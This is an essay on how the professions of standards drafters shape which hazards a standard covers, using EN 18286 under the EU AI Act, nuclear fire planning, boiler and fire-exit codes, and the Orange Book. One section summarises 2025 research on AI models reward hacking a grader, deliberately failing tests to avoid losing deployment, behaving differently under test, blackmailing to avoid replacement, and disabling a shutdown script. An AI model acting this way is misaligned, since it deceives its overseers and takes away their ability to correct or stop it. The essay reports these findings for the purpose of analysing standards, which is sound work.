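# How the professions of standards drafters shape what counts as AI safety

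## How a standard is written, and what a drafter's profession might change

A technical standard is a document in which a committee sets requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation. Standards exist for screw threads and shipping containers, and over the past few years committees have written a series of them for artificial intelligence. Most standards are voluntary, but they gain force when a law, buyer or insurer refers to them, because a maker can then use having followed the standard as evidence that it did enough.

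Safety standards also influence which hazards, or possible sources of harm, people look for. An auditor who works from the text checks for the hazards it describes. A careful maker can look for others, but must think of them without the standard's help.

The drafters of a standard mostly work for companies, consultancies, universities and public agencies. Their professions include electrical engineering, information security, quality management, audit, law and, more recently, machine learning. Sociologists and historians of technology have long argued that a profession teaches its members to notice some dangers and overlook others. If so, what counts as AI safety depends partly on which professions the drafters come from. Other factors could also explain what they count as safety, most obviously who pays their salaries.

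*Engineering Rules*, Yates and Murphy's history of standard setting since 1880, traces this system to engineers who wanted to prove their status as professionals. Yates told MIT News that the private bodies these engineers founded operate between government regulation and market forces, and Contreras, in a review, reads the book as the history of a movement more than of any industry. The early committees consisted almost wholly of engineers writing about engineered things. *Bias Baked In*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, reports that from the 1980s standard setters also took up quality assurance, environmental management and social responsibility. They kept the old procedure, in which a group of specialists produces a draft that goes through comments and a vote.

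### One standard, from request to law

EN 18286 is the first standard written to support the European Union's AI Act. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems, meaning the policies, records and checks they use to run their own work. Members of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafted it.

The process began in May 2023, when the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write standards supporting its planned AI Act. The request for a quality management standard followed Article 17 of the Act. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith lists what the standard had to cover, including a compliance strategy, design control, testing, data management and incident reporting. Drafters could interpret the list or add to it, but could not remove anything.

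In October 2024, seventeen months later, the standards bodies approved a new work item, the formal proposal to write a particular document. Such a proposal includes a title and a scope, so its author decides very early what the document will be about. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, had already published an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. Smith reports that the Commission's AI Office found it not fully aligned with the Act, and JTC 21 wrote its own standard.

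The writing fell to a working group listed as "Operational aspects" in the German catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). One person can have the most influence at this stage. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026) describes experts negotiating every part of a standard, including its scope and key definitions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions, and that "those who already have a policy can set the frame." Later contributors have to amend someone else's text. The group also works by consensus, which in standards bodies means that no one keeps up serious opposition, not that everyone agrees. One stubborn expert can therefore keep a clause out for a long time, but adding one takes the patience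 of the whole group.

The drafters' influence is clearest in the definitions. In the draft of October 2025, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), most definitions carry a note saying where the wording came from and what the drafters changed. For "quality" they took the definition in ISO 9000, the general vocabulary of quality management, removed "degree of" and "inherent", and added "regulatory". Quality now means meeting regulatory requirements, and a further note excludes customers' expectations, which ISO 9001 includes. Smith remarks that this surprises people who do not know regulatory quality systems. It would probably look normal to someone who has spent a career on medical devices. Other definitions owe less to the drafters. They copied "hazard", defined as a potential source of harm, unchanged from an ISO/IEC guide, and took "reasonably foreseeable misuse" almost word for word from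 the Act.

The draft requires the provider to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it doesn't list specific hazards. It leaves much of the detail to a companion standard on risk management, prEN 18228, which was still a working draft at the time. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the document as one of the first parts of a larger set. Drafters also decide how to divide a subject among several documents, and that division can leave a hazard that none of them covers.

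National standards bodies could vote and comment during the public enquiry, which ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status could also comment, among them the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer body ANEC, whose experts had contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). An outsider can point out a missing hazard at this stage, but the working group sorts through the comments, so the people who left the hazard out have a large say in whether it is added.

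The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. At that stage, national bodies accept or reject a finished text and can no longer add anything of substance. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures, dates the adoption to 12 July. EN 18286 became a harmonised standard in October, once the Commission had cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers.

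So drafters have the most freedom in the middle of the process, between the request and the enquiry, but even there it has limits. Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission had joined working-group discussions, especially where fundamental rights were at issue, a step it admitted was exceptional. Much of their evidence comes from unrecorded conversations, and they concede that they cannot tie every claim to a source.

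### Why a trade might matter

The standard sociological account of competition between trades is Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). Abbott defines a profession as an occupation with abstract knowledge that it can use to claim new problems. *The professions as an object of study* (2008), an essay on this work, quotes his examples of beauticians, who can obtain a licence, and estate agents, who can draw up a code of ethics, whereas medicine could go further and take over alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. Abbott uses the term "jurisdiction" for the territory that a profession holds. A profession begins its claim with a diagnosis, classifying a problem in its own terms and so bringing in its own remedies.

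If a committee calls an AI system's misbehaviour a vulnerability, security engineers will expect to deal with it by looking for attackers and closing holes. If the committee calls it a nonconformity, quality managers will expect to handle it, and they will want a record and a corrective action. Neither label is exactly wrong, but some questions go unasked under each.

A later review of Abbott's book, *The system of professions*, points out that his model can show where professions will contest a problem but not which will win. The theory is also about how professions claim problems, so it may not explain a gap in a standard, which could exist because a problem was largely overlooked.

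In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden, a historian at Stanford University, studied how American war planners calculated the blast damage from nuclear bombs but left out the fire damage for half a century. The blast is a wave of high pressure, while the bomb's heat starts fires over a wide area that can merge into one. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents on the subject, gives Eden's example of a 300-kiloton bomb exploded 1,500 feet above the Pentagon, which would set fire to everything within 3.5 to 6.4 miles, a considerably larger area than the blast would wreck. Eden considers it very conservative to estimate that fire doubles the damage.

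The omission of fire was self-perpetuating. By the early 1950s, analysts working for Air Force intelligence could predict blast damage quite accurately with a numerical system called the Vulnerability Number, but they had no equivalent for fire. Before the government blew down a test house in Nevada in March 1953, its staff made the building highly fire-resistant so that flames would not spoil the blast measurements. Such tests improved the blast figures, but planners learned nothing about fire from them. In 1961 the joint planning staff wrote that firestorms "may or may not occur", without pursuing the question.

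Eden calls this an organisational frame. *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (Hughes, 2006) quotes her definition, which starts with "what counts as problems, how problems are represented" and goes on to the strategies an organisation will use and the limits it places on a solution. Three analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research arm, wrote in 1952 that a five-megaton bomb on a city must be expected to start a firestorm reaching four miles out, but the formula never took this into account.

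Harold Brode, a physicist who worked on weapons effects for decades, says in *Book Review on Fire* (Brode, 2005) that civil engineers with experience in structural dynamics played important roles in writing the formula, and that no comparable experts on fire took part. This is a clear example of a professional frame, but Eden begins her own explanation with the organisation. In *Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006), she argues that an organisation's history and goals determine which practitioners it recruits, and that the practitioners then do what they know how to do. On her account, the engineers' training helped sustain the omission of fire but did not start it.

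Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments that Count* describes a related case in missile defence. Its key idea is the disciplinary repertoire, the codified knowledge and mathematical rules with which experts frame a new problem. American science advisers of the 1950s knew that a defence against missiles would need very fast computers. They had no way to analyse what could go wrong with the computers, so they used physics to assess radar and missile performance. Advisers could speak with authority about catastrophic software failure only decades later, after computing had become a science. *The problem of missile defence* (Webber, 2014) adds that the Reagan administration began to recognise the risk of such failure in 1985, when a senior software engineer resigned from the programme over it.

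Sharing a repertoire did not make people agree. Cimbala (2014) stresses that physicists disagreed among themselves about whether missile defence was feasible or desirable, and so did computer scientists. Their training gave them a list of things to argue about, which is roughly what a standard provides too.

### Four explanations for a missing hazard

Drafters' training is one possible reason a standard omits a hazard. Their employers may instead have preferred the omission, or their mandate (the law, request or customer they were serving) may not have covered the hazard. Or nobody may have known how to measure it, which would have made a requirement hard to write and harder to audit.

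All four turn up in the quarrel over Eden's book, *Whole World on Fire*. The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) argues for the last, saying that early planners had no reliable calculations of mass fire to use because none existed until the 1980s. This is a fair defence for the 1950s, although Brode replies that putting as much effort into fire as into blast might have produced an answer sooner. The defence is weaker for later years. In 1983 Brode and a colleague reported that fire damage could be as predictable as blast damage, and further work turned this into a method that planners could use. Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the planning staff, still cancelled the research in the early 1990s. "Fire is gravy," he said. Colley still thought fire was unpredictable, and some researchers agreed with him. Eden admits that she treated the physics as settled when politically it was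 not.

Organisational interests are harder to dismiss than Eden allows. Counting only blast made each bomb look weaker, so the plan needed more of them, and an air force might not object to that. In 1960 the head of the Navy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, and the White House science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, both complained of the excess. Burke also saw the new planning staff as an Air Force power play, so the sharpest critics were not disinterested either. In *Book Review on Fire*, Eden (2005) insists that she argues "vigorously" against organisational interests as the cause, and she found no sign of deliberate concealment.

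A comparison with British or Soviet planners, who had similar engineers but different customers, would best help explain why American planners left out fire damage. If the British or Soviets had counted it, the American customer would be the likelier cause. If they had left it out too, the likelier cause would be the engineers' training or the state of the science. Eden asked historians about the British and retired generals about the Soviets, but got no clear answer.

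The same kind of comparison can be made for AI standards, at least in principle.

| Explanation | What should turn up if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters' training | Drafters from one trade omit the hazard under different employers and mandates; a committee that includes another trade covers it | The same drafters discuss the hazard freely in their other work |
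| Employers' interests | Covering the hazard would cost the employers money; their own staff know about it; objections in committee follow company lines | The gap also appears in documents whose drafters' employers had nothing to lose |
| Mandate or customer | The law or request omits the hazard too; the same drafters cover it for a different customer | The mandate names the hazard, or plainly leaves room for it, and the drafters pass over it |
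| No way to measure it | No accepted test existed at the time; other trades left the hazard out as well; a later edition adds it once a test appears | A usable test existed, or the document includes other hazards that nobody could measure |

The last cell matters more than it may seem, because the draft of EN 18286 covers harm to fundamental rights, and a note to its definition of severity explains that the term implies no numerical measure. Since drafters can write requirements about dignity and discrimination, they need to give further reasons if they claim that some other hazard was too vague to include.

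When a mandate requires drafters to address a subject their profession has not prepared them for, they may cover it thinly rather than omit it. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts, Gornet (2025) found that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused these technical specialists, and that standards bodies avoided hard value choices by keeping their texts general.

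A drafter's training and the employer's interest are hard to separate in practice, because the employer chooses whom to send. A firm that treats AI as a compliance matter will send a compliance officer. Training is the better explanation only if the gap persists when the employer or the mandate changes. The useful records are successive drafts, comments and the replies to them, source notes on definitions, and the drafters' other publications. Dates also matter, because a standard did not omit a hazard if nobody had described it when the committee met.

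Much of this cannot be found out for the European standards, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish lists of participants and their code of conduct requires people at meetings not to reveal who else was there. Corporate Europe Observatory searched social media and found 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55 per cent. This is good evidence about employers, though people's online descriptions of themselves may be inaccurate. Corporate Europe Observatory did not count how many were engineers, lawyers or auditors.

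### Safety, security and systems that pursue something else

Safety engineers and security specialists both write AI standards, but they focus on different causes of harm. Engineers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and safety engineers mostly study accidents, such as those caused by a worn part, a design error or a tired operator. Security is protection against people who mean to do damage. The two fields use different methods because of this difference in causes. A safety engineer can learn a good deal from how often valves have failed, but past frequencies are much less useful for predicting attacks, because attackers look for the moment when a failure would do the most harm.

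An alignment failure fits neither profession well. It occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended, without an attacker or a broken part. Like an accident, it is unintended, but the system may search for gaps in its constraints or hide what it has done, as an intruder would. The draft of EN 18286 defines "hazard" broadly enough to include such failures. However, it describes use in terms of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and neither term prompts a provider to consider what the system might do on its own while everyone is using it properly.

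Five concerns recur in alignment research. The examples here date from 2025, so drafters who finished in 2023 could not have used them, although researchers had described some of the underlying problems years before.

Reward hacking means earning a high score by a route that the trainers or testers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast program, it found the answer that the grading software had already computed and returned that.

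A model deceives when it creates a false impression in a way that serves some end. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, o3 deliberately got chemistry questions wrong after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment.

A model may also behave differently when tested, which undermines any standard that relies on tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, and in some cases its misbehaviour increased.

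Unauthorised action concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email to carry out tasks in several steps. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models from several developers acted as email agents in a fictional company and sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced.

Loss of control is more a situation than a behaviour. It means people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. Palisade Research produced a very small version of this in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). In its tests, o3 sometimes disabled the script that was about to switch it off, in a few runs even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

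## Boilers and burning buildings: two early American codes

Two American safety codes from the early twentieth century are a first test of the four explanations (training, employers, mandate and the lack of a measure). Mechanical engineers wrote a code to prevent boiler explosions, a hazard they already knew how to calculate. People from the fire insurance business wrote standards against building fires, and for about fifteen years they gave much less thought to how people inside would get out.

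### A hazard that engineers could calculate

Steam powered most American factories in the late nineteenth century, and the boilers that produced it often blew up. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 explosions in 1880, the year the society was founded, and more than 2,000 in the society's first decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so at least one boiler in 500 exploded in an average year.

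The society's founders built pumps, engines and steel plants, so they knew boilers well, but their first aims were modest. They wanted to exchange technical information and have a place to meet. They discussed screw threads at the first meeting and were considering uniform boiler tests by 1885. Despite its members' expertise, the society did not produce a safety code for boilers until it was 34 years old.

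On 20 March 1905 a boiler explosion levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. ASME puts the toll at 58 dead and 117 injured. A five-member Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules then drew up a short document, which the state legislature endorsed. It limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch (psi) and gave guidelines for plugs and rivets. The board was a state body, although ASME's history presents it as the society's own.

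The society followed in 1911, when its president, Colonel Edward Meier, proposed a code. According to ASME, Meier was also president of a boiler company and an active member of the boiler makers' trade association. John Stevens, a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee, and manufacturers, users and government agencies all took part. The 114-page first edition, *Rules for the Construction of Stationary Boilers and for Allowable Working Pressures*, is dated 1914 but came out in 1915.

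A short calculation connects the two halves of that title. Imagine a boiler as a closed cylinder of radius r and length L, cut in half lengthwise. Steam at pressure p pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the area of the cut, which is 2r wide and L long. Two strips of metal hold the halves together, each with thickness t and length L. Dividing the force (p × 2r × L) by the area of metal (2t × L) gives the force on each square inch of the wall, which engineers call the hoop stress:

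hoop stress = p × r / t

At 80 psi, a typical pressure in 1890, a boiler six feet across with a wall three-eighths of an inch thick has a hoop stress of 80 × 36 / 0.375, or 7,680 psi. Boiler steel of the period broke at about 55,000 psi. A riveted seam might keep three quarters of that strength, and designers commonly allowed a fifth of what remained, or 8,250 psi. The boiler is within that limit but would exceed it at any pressure above about 86 psi. ASME reports that many users turned up the pressure to get more work out of their boilers. At 120 psi, the stress in the same wall is 11,520 psi, and the safety factor is about three and a half instead of the customary five.

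This hazard suited the engineers well. They could reduce it to a grade of steel, a plate thickness, a rivet pattern and a safety valve that opened before the pressure passed the limit. An inspector could check most of these with simple instruments. But a boiler could also burst because a tired fireman let the water run low, and no calculation of wall thickness would prevent that.

Employers' interests don't reliably predict who supported the code. Some manufacturers opposed any limit on steam pressure, and several railway managers wanted separate inspection rules. John Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, complained in 1914 of propaganda for state control of boiler design and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. But Meier, who had proposed the code, also made boilers. A firm that already built strong boilers, or sold them in several states, might well have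 preferred one set of rules.

The code's effect on the number of explosions is less certain than its reputation suggests. ASME credits it with a significant contribution to public safety, but *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives explosion counts only for the years before the code. A fall in explosions after 1915 would not prove that the code was responsible, because factories were also switching from steam engines to electric motors and states were adopting inspection laws.

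### Insurers and their buildings

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) grew out of a disagreement over standards for automatic sprinklers, which are ceiling pipes with valves that open in the heat of a fire. According to NFPA, there were nine different standards around Boston alone. *Growth, challenges, and milestones*, in Fire and Safety Journal Americas, explains that insurers were paying large claims and wanted systems that worked. In March 1896 a conference in New York adopted common rules for pipes and spacing. *Report of Committee on Automatic Sprinkler Protection*, by Crosby, Anderson and colleagues, including the sprinkler manufacturer Frederick Grinnell, sets out these rules. On 6 November eighteen men met again at the offices of the New York Board of Fire Underwriters to form the association. According to Firefighter Nation, all of them came from fire insurance organisations.

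A fire insurance policy covered a building and its contents, so the insurer owed nothing for workers killed in a fire. The association's early standards dealt mostly with sprinklers, pumps, hoses, fire doors and fireproof walls. *Fire Protection History-Part 145* (2013), by the building-code consultant Richard Schulte, transcribes a May 1911 speech in which the association's president, William Merrill, listed its achievements. Merrill named fire windows, fire doors, hose, signalling systems and more, but not stairs or exits. He said the specifications came largely from "men whose daily avocation is the analysis of fire risks".

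The association's constitution had always given its purpose as preventing the loss of "life and property by fire", so its mandate does not explain the gap. But its members collected information mainly about property. They filled in a report form after each fire, and until 1914 the form had no question about deaths or injuries. The nuclear war planners in Lynn Eden's history later made much the same mistake, measuring blast carefully but learning nothing about fire.

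Legislators were also writing rules about escape decades before the insurers wrote about the hazard. New York City required fire escapes on tenements in 1860, and an 1871 law extended the requirement to public buildings, as André (2006) recounts in *Fire Escapes in Urban America*. Many of these escapes were dreadful. Some were bare vertical ladders, and others filled up with snow or household goods.

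The historian Sara Wermiel has studied why experts who knew all this still neglected exits. McSwain (2000), in a review of Wermiel's book *The Fireproof Building*, explains that builders wanted fireproof construction partly because they feared fires that could destroy a whole city. They replaced wooden floors with brick arches, iron beams and hollow tile, and learned to insulate the iron. Such a building could survive a fire that destroyed its contents and killed its occupants. According to the design podcast 99% Invisible, which interviewed Wermiel, people thought of exits as a problem for tenements and other poor buildings, and assumed a first-class building was safe in itself.

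This belief extended well beyond the insurance business. After a fire at New York's Windsor Hotel in 1899, the *New York Times* ridiculed a proposal for more iron fire escapes, comparing them to a cage of red-hot ladders around a tinderbox. It wanted slow-burning construction instead, a position close to the insurers'. Hotel owners also disliked fire escapes, partly for their looks.

The Iroquois Theatre in Chicago was new and fireproof, and it survived the fire of December 1903 in which about 600 people died. Steps stood in front of some doors, there were no exit signs, and nobody had yet attached the ladders to the outside fire escapes. Large parts of Baltimore burned down a few weeks later. NFPA's executive committee responded to both disasters by proposing to admit engineering and technical associations, according to the report transcribed in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 29*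 (2011). The association opened its membership in 1904, but did not set up a general committee on escape for almost another decade.

### The Triangle fire

On 25 March 1911 a fire started at the Triangle Shirtwaist Company, a blouse manufacturer on the top three floors of the ten-storey Asch Building in New York. It killed 146 people. A building of that size needed three staircases, but the developer had said it would be used for storage, so the city accepted two and a thin fire escape. Many workers on the tenth floor climbed to the roof, and most of those on the eighth got down the stairs. On the ninth, the crowd pressed against doors that opened inwards, while people from the floor below filled the stairs. The fire escape collapsed. One door was allegedly locked, but Wermiel believes the stairs were too narrow and winding for the crowd in any case. The building survived in good condition,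 and New York University still uses it.

The NFPA met in the same city two months later. *Fire Protection History-Part 153* (Schulte, 2013) reprints the report of the NFPA's Committee on Fireproof Construction. The report first mentions the Asch Building as an example of water damage. Water had leaked through the floors and spoiled everything below the fire, and the committee wanted builders to waterproof floors better.

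The committee also wrote that the Asch Building and Iroquois Theatre fires showed "in a horrible way" how a fire could do modest damage to property and kill hundreds of people. It urged cities to require the Philadelphia fire tower, a brick stairwell that people entered from an outside gallery, so that smoke could not easily follow them. But it insisted that the function of a fireproof building was to protect its contents. It wanted builders to first divide the space into small sections, then provide sprinklers or similar devices, and "lastly safe means of escape". It compared relying on fire escapes to fighting an epidemic by giving the town a good railway to leave on.

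Putting the staircase last makes some sense, because nobody has to flee a fire that a sprinkler has put out. That order is less help to people in a building without sprinklers, such as the Asch Building. The passage is the clearest evidence that these drafters thought differently from other people about the same event, because they put the staircase last even though they knew how many had died and could describe a good one.

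### New people on the committee

In June 1913 the association's executive committee created a Committee on Safety to Life, citing the importance that the subject "now occupies in the public mind". *Fire Protection History-Part 90* (Schulte, 2012) lists the employers of fourteen members besides the chairman, H. W. Forster. Only two of the fourteen worked for fire insurers or their local boards. Several came from accident prevention, a newer trade concerned with injuries at work. The members also included New Jersey's labour commissioner, an engineer from New York's factory inspectorate, a government physicist and an official of a fire extinguisher company. The committee declared that it represented "practically every known phase of interest in accident prevention", although it had no member from a trade union.

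At first the committee could advise on existing standards but not change them. Its early programme included promoting sprinklers as a way of saving lives. Sprinklers do save lives, but insurers had long recommended them for other reasons. The committee had more to learn from the states about exits. New York's law of 1913 limited the number of people on each floor according to the width of the stairs, allowing fourteen people for every 22 inches. This was meant to let everyone in the building stand inside the enclosed stairwell at once, even if nobody moved.

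By 1918 Forster had a scheme for factories, which the association debated at the meeting transcribed in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 271* (2014). The committee had compared its rules with every factory disaster it knew of, and none had happened in a building that the rules would have allowed. It was now using fatal fires to test a standard, though only a few years earlier the association's forms had not recorded deaths.

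The meeting then debated horizontal exits, which are doors through a fire wall into another part of the same floor. The committee wanted to let an owner with such an exit put up to 200 per cent more people in the building. A speaker named Williams objected that in real factories, loaded trucks stop in these doorways and tenants put shelves across them. The meeting cut the allowance to 100 per cent, and to 50 per cent where different tenants occupied the two sides.

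Forster still reasoned like an engineer. Asked why the scheme gave no credit for fire drills, he answered that drills were "eminently a human equation", whereas the report was "an engineering proposition", and also that nearly every state already required drills in factories. But he also said that the calculation assumed unblocked doors and people of average width who were not disabled. The committee's purpose was to save lives, and it had begun with the part of the problem that it could physically measure.

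Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 180* (2013) describes the school code of 1922, which required that everyone be able to leave within three minutes. The code allowed 22 inches of stair width for each file of people and assumed that 45 people a minute could pass in each file. Its example is a four-storey school with 9,000 square feet on each floor. Half of that is teaching space, so at 20 square feet per pupil each floor holds 225. The stairs must serve the top two floors, or 450 people. One file allows 135 people to leave in three minutes, so the school needs 3.3 files, which means two staircases each wide enough for two files. The drafters added a third staircase in case fire or smoke blocked one of the others.

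This is no harder than the boiler formula, and an insurance engineer could have done it in 1896 if the data had existed. To find out how many people an office building holds, the committee had to send people to count the occupants of twelve buildings in Philadelphia, with men on loan from the fire department and the fire marshal. For some other questions, the committee went ahead without exact figures. Forster said in 1918, in answer to a question, that it had decided "purely by judgment" which factories were low, moderate or high hazard.

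The association was by then preparing a national exits code at the request of the American Engineering Standards Committee, which coordinated the work of standards writers. More people joined to help, including an architect, a fire chief, a representative of building owners and a member of the plasterers' union. Frances Perkins, later President Franklin Roosevelt's Secretary of Labor, was already on the Safety to Life committee. She had been executive secretary of the Committee on Safety that formed after the Triangle fire, according to OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. The drafters of the school code wrote that property damage "is not the concern of this code", reversing the priorities of 1911. NFPA issued the Building Exits Code in 1927. Bukowski and Kuligowski's *The Basis for Egress Provisions in U.S. Building Codes* identifies it as the predecessor of today's Life Safety Code.

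### Money, training and public anger

For the years before 1911, nobody can cleanly separate the influence of the insurers' interests from that of their engineers' training. A man who inspected mills for a fire insurer learned to estimate what would burn and what it would cost, which was what his employer paid him to do. Either influence would lead to good sprinkler rules and poor exits.

Two later events count against the idea that their training blinded them. In May 1913, a month before the Committee on Safety to Life existed, NFPA's Committee on Fire-resistive Construction presented specifications at the annual meeting that covered stairs, smokeproof towers and exit capacity in detail. The new committee called them "splendid" in its own report. The association's building specialists could therefore write well about escape once they took it seriously. The second event was the appointment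 of F. E. Cabot of the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters to the Safety to Life committee in 1913. He had helped write the first sprinkler rules in 1896 and was still in the same trade when he took on this new assignment.

The case for financial interest also gets stronger after 1911. During the 1910s most American states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries and deaths at work regardless of fault. Employers insured themselves against this cost, so some insurers now lost money when workers died. People from that business soon sat on the committee. In 1918 a speaker named Weaver asked whether "the financial motive is not the dominant one". His example was elevator safety locks, which sold badly because installing them didn't lower building managers' premiums. Forster answered that no fewer than four men on the committee were in liability insurance, all in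 important positions, and that he hoped for the industry's support.

That is not quite proof, because the accident-prevention specialists sent by liability insurers differed from fire insurance engineers in training as well as in who paid them. Stronger evidence would be a fire insurance engineer who changed his mind about exits after moving to a liability insurer, but the membership lists are not detailed enough to show such a case. On the available evidence, interests and assignments probably determined whether the drafters considered escape. Their training had more effect on how they approached it, which is why they had precise rules for the width of a staircase and none for a fire drill.

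Public anger clearly came before the new members. Robert Kohn, NFPA's president in 1914, told the annual meeting that great catastrophes had advanced the association's cause. He doubted that "even great loss of property" could have done as much as the deaths in New York, as Schulte (2012) records in *Fire Protection History-Part 76*. The deaths led to investigations and strict new laws, and legislators then turned to the association for standards. Kohn was well placed to judge because he was an architect, not an insurance man, and a 1913 conference list in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 85* (2012) shows him as president of both NFPA and New York's Committee of Safety.

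Still, anger cannot be the whole explanation, because the Iroquois fire had killed about four times as many people and had also caused an uproar. Chicago's mayor closed theatres across the city, and inspectors went through those in New York. NFPA responded by admitting new kinds of member, but seven years later its fireproofing committee was still putting escape last. By 1913 New York had a law that tied occupancy to exits, employers in many states had to pay compensation for workers' deaths, and the association had a president from outside the insurance business. Any of these changes might have helped bring about the exits code. But broadening the membership in 1904 had not been enough by itself, and the code came only after the association assigned a particular group to write about escape.

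## Military secrecy and the Orange Book

In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. It graded operating systems by how well they kept classified information from people without permission to read it. Its drafters worked for several employers but wrote mainly for one customer, so it is a good case for separating the effects of a drafter's training from those of a customer's demands.

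Specialists now usually divide computer security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means information reaches only the people entitled to it. Integrity means nobody alters the information improperly, and availability means people can get it when they need it. The Orange Book covered confidentiality in great detail and the other two only thinly.

### An Air Force problem

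Early computers ran one person's job at a time, so a military agency could protect its secrets by locking the room. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly flew unclassified cargo and passengers, but sometimes had to classify a mission. By 1970, it wanted to keep classified and unclassified information on the same computers and let people without a security clearance use them, according to Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Lipner worked on this problem at MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, and later reviewed drafts of the Orange Book.

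A Pentagon task force under Willis Ware of RAND reported in 1970 that existing technology could not protect classified data on a computer shared with uncleared users. Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a new doctorate in computer science, thought the report listed problems but offered almost no solutions. He commissioned a second panel, which estimated in 1972 that the lack of secure shared systems cost $100 million a year. The panel recommended building a reference monitor, a part of the system that checks every attempt by a program to access data. It should be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to analyse completely.

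The main worry was the programs themselves. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications, said in 1967 that programs "must be considered to be hostile". Daniel Edwards, also of the NSA, introduced the term "Trojan horse" for a program that does its visible job while covertly doing something else, such as copying a secret file into an unclassified one. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how teams that tried to break into military systems seemed always to succeed, even after expensive repairs. Schell concluded that nobody could make a system secure by patching it, and that engineers first needed a mathematical definition of security.

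### The Bell-LaPadula rules

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied the definition at MITRE, in work that the Air Force funded between 1972 and 1976. Their model gives a level to every subject (a user, or a program acting for one) and to every object (such as a file). Number the levels 0 for Unclassified, 1 for Confidential, 2 for Secret and 3 for Top Secret, and write L(s) for the subject's level and L(o) for the object's. In simplified form, the model has two mandatory rules:

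- No read up: s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- No write down: s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

The first rule copies the practice for paper documents. The second had no equivalent on paper, because the military trusted people with clearances not to copy secrets into unclassified files. It could not trust their programs in the same way. Suppose a program s reads file a and writes to file b. The first rule gives L(a) ≤ L(s) and the second gives L(s) ≤ L(b), so L(a) ≤ L(b). Information therefore can't move to a lower level, whatever the program does. Bell and LaPadula added a discretionary rule, under which individuals decide who else may use a file, within the limits set by the mandatory rules.

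Suppose a supply clerk has a Confidential clearance (level 1) and is on the access list for a Secret (level 2) ledger of artillery shells. The ledger shows that a depot received 500 shells, issued 100 and has 400 left. The system doesn't let the clerk read the ledger, because 1 is less than 2, but it does let the clerk write to it, because 2 is greater than 1. The clerk can therefore change 400 to 40, and can't read the entry back to check it. The ledger is then wrong, but the system is still secure by the model's definition, because no secret has reached anyone without clearance.

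A designer could forbid writing upwards, but the model did not require this, and a ban would not protect the ledger from a careless or hostile program running at the Secret level. Similarly, these rules could stop a modern AI agent from leaking a file but not from falsifying one at its own level.

The rules were also awkward to apply. A program that sends documents to printers has to handle both Top Secret and Unclassified files, which breaks the second rule. Designers had to exempt such programs and show separately that the programs were trustworthy. Information could also leak through side effects. If a system blocks changes to a file while someone is reading it, a Top Secret program can open and close an unclassified file in a pattern, and a lower-level program can decode the pattern by trying to write to the file. Specialists call such routes covert channels, and designers found that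 they could reduce the leakage but not remove every channel.

### A ladder for procurement officers

By the late 1970s the Defense Department had decided to grade the security of commercial computer systems instead of paying contractors to build secure ones. Grace Nibaldi, later Grace Hammonds, sketched a grading scale at MITRE in 1979. In 1981 the department set up a Computer Security Center at the NSA, with Schell as deputy director.

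Marvin Schaefer, a mathematician who had spent years breaking into operating systems and designing secure ones, became the centre's chief scientist in April 1982. In his memoir, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, he names the early writing group as Schell, Edwards, Nibaldi, Mario Tinto, the consultant James Anderson, Peter Tasker of MITRE and himself. Sheila Brand, whom Lipner calls the primary author, soon arrived to lead the centre's standards work. The group released a pale blue draft in May 1982 and hoped to finish by October, but the comments filled file drawers. Brand kept a record of each comment and how the group handled it.

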